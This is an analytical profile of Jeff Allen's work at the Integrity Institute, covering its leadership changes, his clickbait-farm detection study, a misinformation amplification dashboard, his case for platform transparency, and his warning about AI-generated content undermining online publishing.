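For the first three years, Massachi ran the organisation as executive director and Allen led its research. Massachi left in 2024, and the only accounts of why are the two founders' own announcements. In *A big announcement*, Massachi wrote that he was ready to rest after three years of "nonstop work", and that he wanted to support US democracy and elections in a way that had to be "outside Integrity Institute's methods and positioning". The second reason fits the oath's rule on partisanship, and US law also bars charities of this type from supporting candidates.

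In *Important news from Integrity Institute*, Allen thanked him and set out a transition plan. Neither man mentioned a disagreement, but people rarely do when announcing a departure.

Allen became one of a leadership team of three rather than taking over as executive director. He stayed in charge of research, Rachel Townsend ran operations as managing director, and David Jay temporarily led the community team. But Allen had more responsibility than his title suggests. The 2024 tax return lists him as the Institute's principal officer, and he was also its secretary, treasurer and a board member. He worked full-time, for a salary of about $103,000.

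Later that year the Integrity Institute's *Get To Know Our New Interim ED and New Board Members*, a letter that Allen signed, introduced Karin Sabey as interim executive director. She had managed healthcare institutions and then led several non-profits through periods of change. She was to put the organisation in order while it looked for a permanent head. Samidh Chakrabarti, who had worked at Facebook with many of the Institute's founding team, had become chair of the board in May.

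The search ended with Alba Cruz-Hacker, who introduced herself to members on 4 November in the Integrity Institute's *A Message From Our New CEO* (2025). Her biography describes more than twenty years of running organisations and doesn't mention a job on a platform's integrity team. Since Massachi left, the Institute has twice chosen a professional manager to run it and left the research to Allen.

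The Institute's staff page, which is more recent than Cruz-Hacker's appointment, reflects that division, listing her as chief executive and Allen as head of research, with three other staff. His job is to turn the members' experience into research and advise companies, policymakers, academics and civil society groups. The page names four board members, and Allen is no longer among them. It is unclear when he gave up his seat.

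Allen is almost certainly still chief research officer. Jackson used that title for him on the Tech Policy Press site in November 2025, although on the site's page about Allen his title is given as "chief science officer".

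## What has he done and argued as chief research officer?

In one of his earliest projects at the Institute, Allen returned to the clickbait farms he had studied in 2019, this time without Facebook's internal data. With MIT Technology Review, he looked for farms run from Cambodia and Vietnam, where operators were making money from the political crisis in Myanmar. The magazine published the results in November 2021.

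### Finding clickbait farms from outside

The study used data from CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that tracked how posts on public pages performed. It also used Facebook's Publisher Lists, which recorded the publishers that had registered for the company's payment programmes.

According to Hao, Allen wrote a program that grouped pages if they posted in a highly coordinated way and wrote for speakers of languages used mainly outside the operators' country. A page run from Cambodia but written in Burmese would meet the second condition. The team then checked whether each group included or heavily promoted a page registered for payments.

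A common way to detect coordination is to measure the overlap in what pages post, though Hao doesn't give the program's formula. Suppose one page posts 50 links in a week, another posts 60, and 40 of the links are the same. That makes 70 different links, so the overlap is 40 ÷ 70, or 57%. Two unrelated pages that post as much might have 3 links in common out of 107, or 3%. The program joins pages whose overlap is above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is too low, it will join unrelated pages whose owners read the same newspaper, and if it is too high, it will miss farms that vary their posts.

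Allen and the magazine found over 2,000 pages in the two countries. The true number could be higher, because CrowdTangle didn't track every page. But some of the pages may not have been farms. Such a program could also flag exiled journalists who write in Burmese from abroad and post the same articles on several pages, and Hao gives no error rate.

The same method found more than 400 foreign-run pages aimed mainly at Americans. The search excluded countries where English is the main language, so it would have missed pages run from Britain. One group, run partly from Macedonia, had eight Facebook pages for women and LGBTQ people, two of them with more than 1.5 million followers each.

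Osborne, the company's spokesman, called the analysis "flawed" because many of the pages hadn't earned money on Facebook. Hao accepted that the figures covered pages that were eligible for payment or promoted an eligible page, and didn't measure earnings. Some of Osborne's information made the problem look larger. The study had found that 35% of the pages had registered directly for payments in the previous two years, but he said that about half of the Cambodian ones had registered at some time and that only 30 of those were still earning. Facebook's lists showed that clickbait pages could stay in the programmes for hundreds of days before the company removed them.

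Soon after the magazine contacted Facebook, operators of clickbait pages in Myanmar began complaining online that they had lost access to Instant Articles. Osborne wouldn't discuss the company's latest enforcement, so the timing is the only evidence that the study led to the loss of access.

Allen released his code so that other researchers could check and improve it. They would now need another source of data, because Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. That May, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) had published a letter objecting that the closure would weaken outside scrutiny of that year's elections.

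### The misinformation dashboard

For the US midterm elections of 2022, Allen studied how much extra attention an account gets when it posts something false. Allen, in *Misinformation Amplification Analysis and Tracking Dashboard*, defines an amplification factor for each false post:

factor = engagement on the false post ÷ average engagement on the same account's earlier posts

The false posts come from the published work of fact checkers in an international network. The average covers the account's posts from the previous two weeks, or its last 15 posts if there are too few in that time. If an account's posts usually get 200 likes, comments and shares, and a false claim that polling stations are closing early gets 2,000, the factor is 10.

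Allen calculates a figure for a whole platform by averaging the logarithms of the posts' factors, so that a few very large factors don't dominate. For example, three posts with factors of 1, 10 and 100 have an ordinary average of 37, but their logarithms are 0, 1 and 2, which average 1 and correspond to a factor of 10.

The first results were:

| Platform | Engagement counted | Average factor | 90% confidence interval |
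|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Likes, replies and retweets | 35 | 25 to 51 |
| TikTok | Views | 29 | 9.5 to 91 |
| YouTube | Views | 6.1 | 3.3 to 12 |
| Facebook | Reactions, comments and shares | 4.2 | 3.5 to 5.0 |
| Instagram | Likes and comments | 2.9 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

MediaPost's *TikTok And Twitter Amplify Most Misinformation, Report Finds* reports a sample of almost 600 posts from September 2022. Most came from Facebook and Twitter, and TikTok's interval is so wide that its true amplification factor could be well above or well below Twitter's.

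Allen attributed the differences to the platforms' design. A retweet took two taps, while sharing on Facebook took more steps, and most TikTok views came from recommendations rather than from followed accounts. Instagram then had few ways for a post to reach people beyond an account's followers. For the same reason, he expected Facebook's factor to rise as it recommended more video, since video posts there already had a factor of 14. Facebook has moved in that direction. People now spend only 17% of their time there on content from friends or accounts they follow, according to the psychologist Jay Van Bavel, quoted in City Journal. It isn't known whether the factor rose too.

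The explanation is plausible, but the factor can't confirm it. The factor reflects both users' behavior and the ranking system's effects, and views on TikTok aren't directly comparable with likes and comments on Instagram.

The choice of posts is also a problem because, as Allen acknowledged, fact checkers are more likely to notice a post that has already spread. A true post that makes the news will also do better than its author's average, but the results include no matching factor for true posts. So a factor of 4 includes both what people gain by lying and what they gain by posting anything striking.

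But an ordinary post will usually have a factor below 1, because a few popular posts raise the account's average. If four posts get 10 likes each and a fifth gets 160, the average is 40, and the first four each have a factor of 0.25. Even a platform average of 1 would therefore mean that false posts were doing better than typical ones.

In the launch letter, the Integrity Institute's *Announcing our Elections Integrity Program*, Allen concluded that Meta's fact-checking programme "is not able to stop the amplification of misinformation". The figures support that literal statement, but they can't show how much worse things would have been without it. He was more generous in his longer account, where he said that fact checks help stop a false claim from going viral again but often arrive too late for the original post, which typically gets 90% of its engagement in less than a day.

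Allen tested whether the programme had distorted the comparison between platforms. When he used only claims that fact checkers had found on both Facebook and Twitter, the gap between the two barely changed.

As the vote approached, Allen's *Misinformation Amplification Analysis in the US Midterm Elections* gave separate factors for false claims about voting and election fraud. Twitter's was 6.6, far below its overall figure of 32 at that point. Facebook's was 3.0 and Instagram's 2.0, neither clearly different from usual. Twitter might have had special safeguards, or the false claims might not have caught on yet. Twitter had also deleted some of the accounts with the most popular false posts, so Allen lacked the earlier posts he needed to calculate their factors. He pointed out that if Twitter had followed the Institute's advice on transparency, he would have known about any safeguards.

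The Institute later repeated the analysis for Nigeria's 2023 election and again found a much larger amplification factor on Twitter than on Facebook, according to its *Misinformation Amplification Analyses*.

Allen also used the data to test the remedy from his 2019 report by calculating PageRank scores for social media accounts and websites together. Sources of false posts rarely scored above 1.25, while the sources that fact checkers relied on often scored above 1.5. By the midterms there were more exceptions, mostly politicians with high scores who exaggerated their achievements.

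The test was fairly easy for PageRank, because fact checkers tend to cite well-known institutions, which have many links. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites a 2019 press report that Facebook already used a PageRank-type score for websites. How much weight the score had in the ranking is not public.

### The case for transparency

Allen told IDDP in 2023 that transparency is "the most important tool we have to change platform incentives". He said that with the right incentives, product changes can come from inside companies, although many people want to tell them how to redesign their products.

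His experience at Facebook helps explain this. In the podcast discussion that Jackson hosted in 2025, Allen said that a few employees often notice a problem early but can't get the company's attention until it causes bad press. Regular disclosure could put outside pressure on the company before a scandal.

In his 2022 talk to doctors, Allen described a Senate hearing at which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said self-harm images made up only 0.05% of what people saw. Senators said test accounts that liked such images received many more of them. Allen said both sides were right. If 1% of users see self-harm images 5% of the time and nobody else sees any, the overall figure is 1% × 5% = 0.05%. He therefore wants platforms to report how many people saw one, two, three or more harmful posts in a given period, and which groups those people belonged to.

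He also wants frequent random samples of the public posts that people see. He complained that the public found out three months late that a link to a Covid conspiracy theory had reached 22 million people on Facebook. To test the ranking system, he suggested sorting posts by predicted engagement and publishing the percentage that are harmful at each level. If the percentage rises with predicted engagement, the system is favouring harmful posts.

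Motyl, Allen and colleagues (2024) made a related argument about safety budgets in *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency*. They wrote that if a platform's own recommendations cause most exposure to harmful content, "it doesn't matter that the company is investing billions" in reducing it (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). The size of a budget doesn't show whether the spending works, but saying it doesn't matter goes too far, since the money might still prevent a lot of harm.

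Allen told IDDP that disclosure could help bad actors, expose private data, or give away trade secrets and a company's competitive edge. He thought bad actors could already work out much of what they needed, and he said these problems "can all be managed", but he didn't explain how.

The risks depend on the data. A count of how many people saw harmful posts needn't identify anyone. Putting researchers in touch with particular users, which Allen also proposed, would need consent and safeguards. A clickbait farm would benefit most from exact ranking weights, because it could learn without experimenting that, for example, a share counted ten times as much as a click.

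There is some evidence that outside access to data changes what companies and governments do. *Case for Transparency* (Shiffman and Silverman, 2025) collects cases in which research with platform data led to better moderation, lawsuits or proposed laws. But a collection of successes can't show how often such research changes nothing, and the authors aren't neutral. Naomi Shiffman was a founding fellow of the Integrity Institute, and Brandon Silverman co-founded CrowdTangle.

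Companies' published figures about themselves have a poorer record. *Platform Transparency Reports*, by the ADL, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, found that most large platforms gave only partial information about the hate content they acted on, and that outsiders could not verify it. Allen's random samples would let outsiders count the harmful posts themselves, although they would still have to trust that the samples were random.

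Ari Waldman, a law professor who took part in the 2025 discussion, worried that a law's meaning shifts at each step inside a company, as lawyers turn it into a policy, managers turn the policy into a plan and engineers turn the plan into code. Safety can end up as paperwork for one department instead of a concern for everyone who designs the product.

Allen replied that 84% of Institute members who answered a survey wanted more regulation of social media. This suggests that people in the industry aren't afraid of new rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would work, and Allen added that the type of policy "really, really matters". He also said that, as far as he could tell, layoffs at Meta had hit user research teams especially hard. Those teams ask people about their bad experiences, and a company will have less information to disclose if it stops asking.

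### Policy advice and joint reports

IDDP made Allen a fellow in 2023 to help guide policy discussions and bring together people who work on social media. In his interview there, he didn't name the senator whose office he had helped or say what came of it. He said that hearings on social media "keep getting better" and credited people on Capitol Hill. Hao's article on the clickbait study is among the documents of a December 2021 House hearing, which shows that the work reached Congress but not that it influenced anyone there.

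The Institute has also advised the US Senate and Ofcom, the British communications regulator. In October 2025 its members responded to a European Commission consultation on transparency rules under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Institute credits the response to "members", so Allen's part in it is unknown. No law or regulation is known to have resulted from this advice.

His contributions to two joint publications are equally hard to identify. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* has ten authors, including Allen and one other person from the Integrity Institute. It grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, and the organisers made the editorial decisions. *Better Feeds*, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) released that March, came from an expert working group. It lists its 16 authors alphabetically by first name, so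 the order doesn't indicate who did what.

The workshop paper describes an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered by three months and then grew.

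A company that judged these changes by the first few weeks would have made the wrong decision, even for its own business. *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms keep some users out of design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. It also calls for companies to disclose their ranking weights and the measures they use to judge their product teams. This last recommendation closely follows Allen's thinking that a team will work for this quarter's clicks if its success depends on them.

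*Better Feeds* also argues that people don't have to choose between today's feeds and chronological ones. It proposes that platforms offer a choice of ranking systems, at least one designed for users' long-term benefit. KGI has since produced a toolkit for legislators, which Civic Tech Field Guide lists under *Modular Legislative Components to Help Spur Algorithmic Feeds that Put People First*. It is unclear whether Allen worked on the toolkit.

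### AI and the "death spiral"

In 2023, Allen applied his view of incentives to AI when he warned of a "death spiral" in online publishing. To illustrate with invented numbers, a reported article costs $500 to produce and earns $600 from advertising, and another site uses AI to rewrite it for $1. If the platform sends a third of the readers to the copy, the original earns $400 and loses $100, while the copy makes a $199 profit. This can happen even if the platform doesn't favor AI content, as long as it ranks the copy high enough to take some of the readers.

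Allen described this as a serious risk, not a certainty. He also called it "an exciting time" and described AI as one of the tools people can use to make things. The workshop paper, published a few months later, suggests that AI could make it cheaper to measure the quality of posts, though it calls that discussion speculative.

His known comments since then are more about the companies than about publishing. In an August 2025 interview, *Can AI break the engagement trap?*, Tech and Social Cohesion summarised his view as that regulatory pressure and transparency "still matter most". In the November 2025 podcast he talked about layoffs and regulation. No public statement by him about the death spiral has been found from 2026.

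AI material has become common. SoftwareSeni's *AI Slop Is Everywhere Now and Here Is the Evidence*, a business blog post, reports a July 2025 study in which Ahrefs, a search analytics company, found some AI-generated content on 86.5% of 600,000 pages that ranked highly on Google. Those pages could include carefully reported articles with one AI-written paragraph, so the figure doesn't show that Google rewards low effort.

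Platforms would also have trouble penalising such material. In an October 2025 audit described in RMIT's *The Repost #08* (2025), five major platforms correctly labelled only 30% of AI-generated test posts. Even a perfect label would only show how someone made a post, not whether it was good. The Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of "AI slop", the popular term for low-quality AI material. The criteria that Allen admired in Google's guidelines, such as effort and originality, avoid part of this problem because they apply to human work too.

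In *Your AI butler will serve you "factslop"*, Gorchinskaya describes a different threat to publishers, one that better ranking wouldn't protect them from. People increasingly get facts from a chatbot or an AI summary above the search results and never open the article the facts came from, so a newspaper could lose readers even if it ranked first for its own story.
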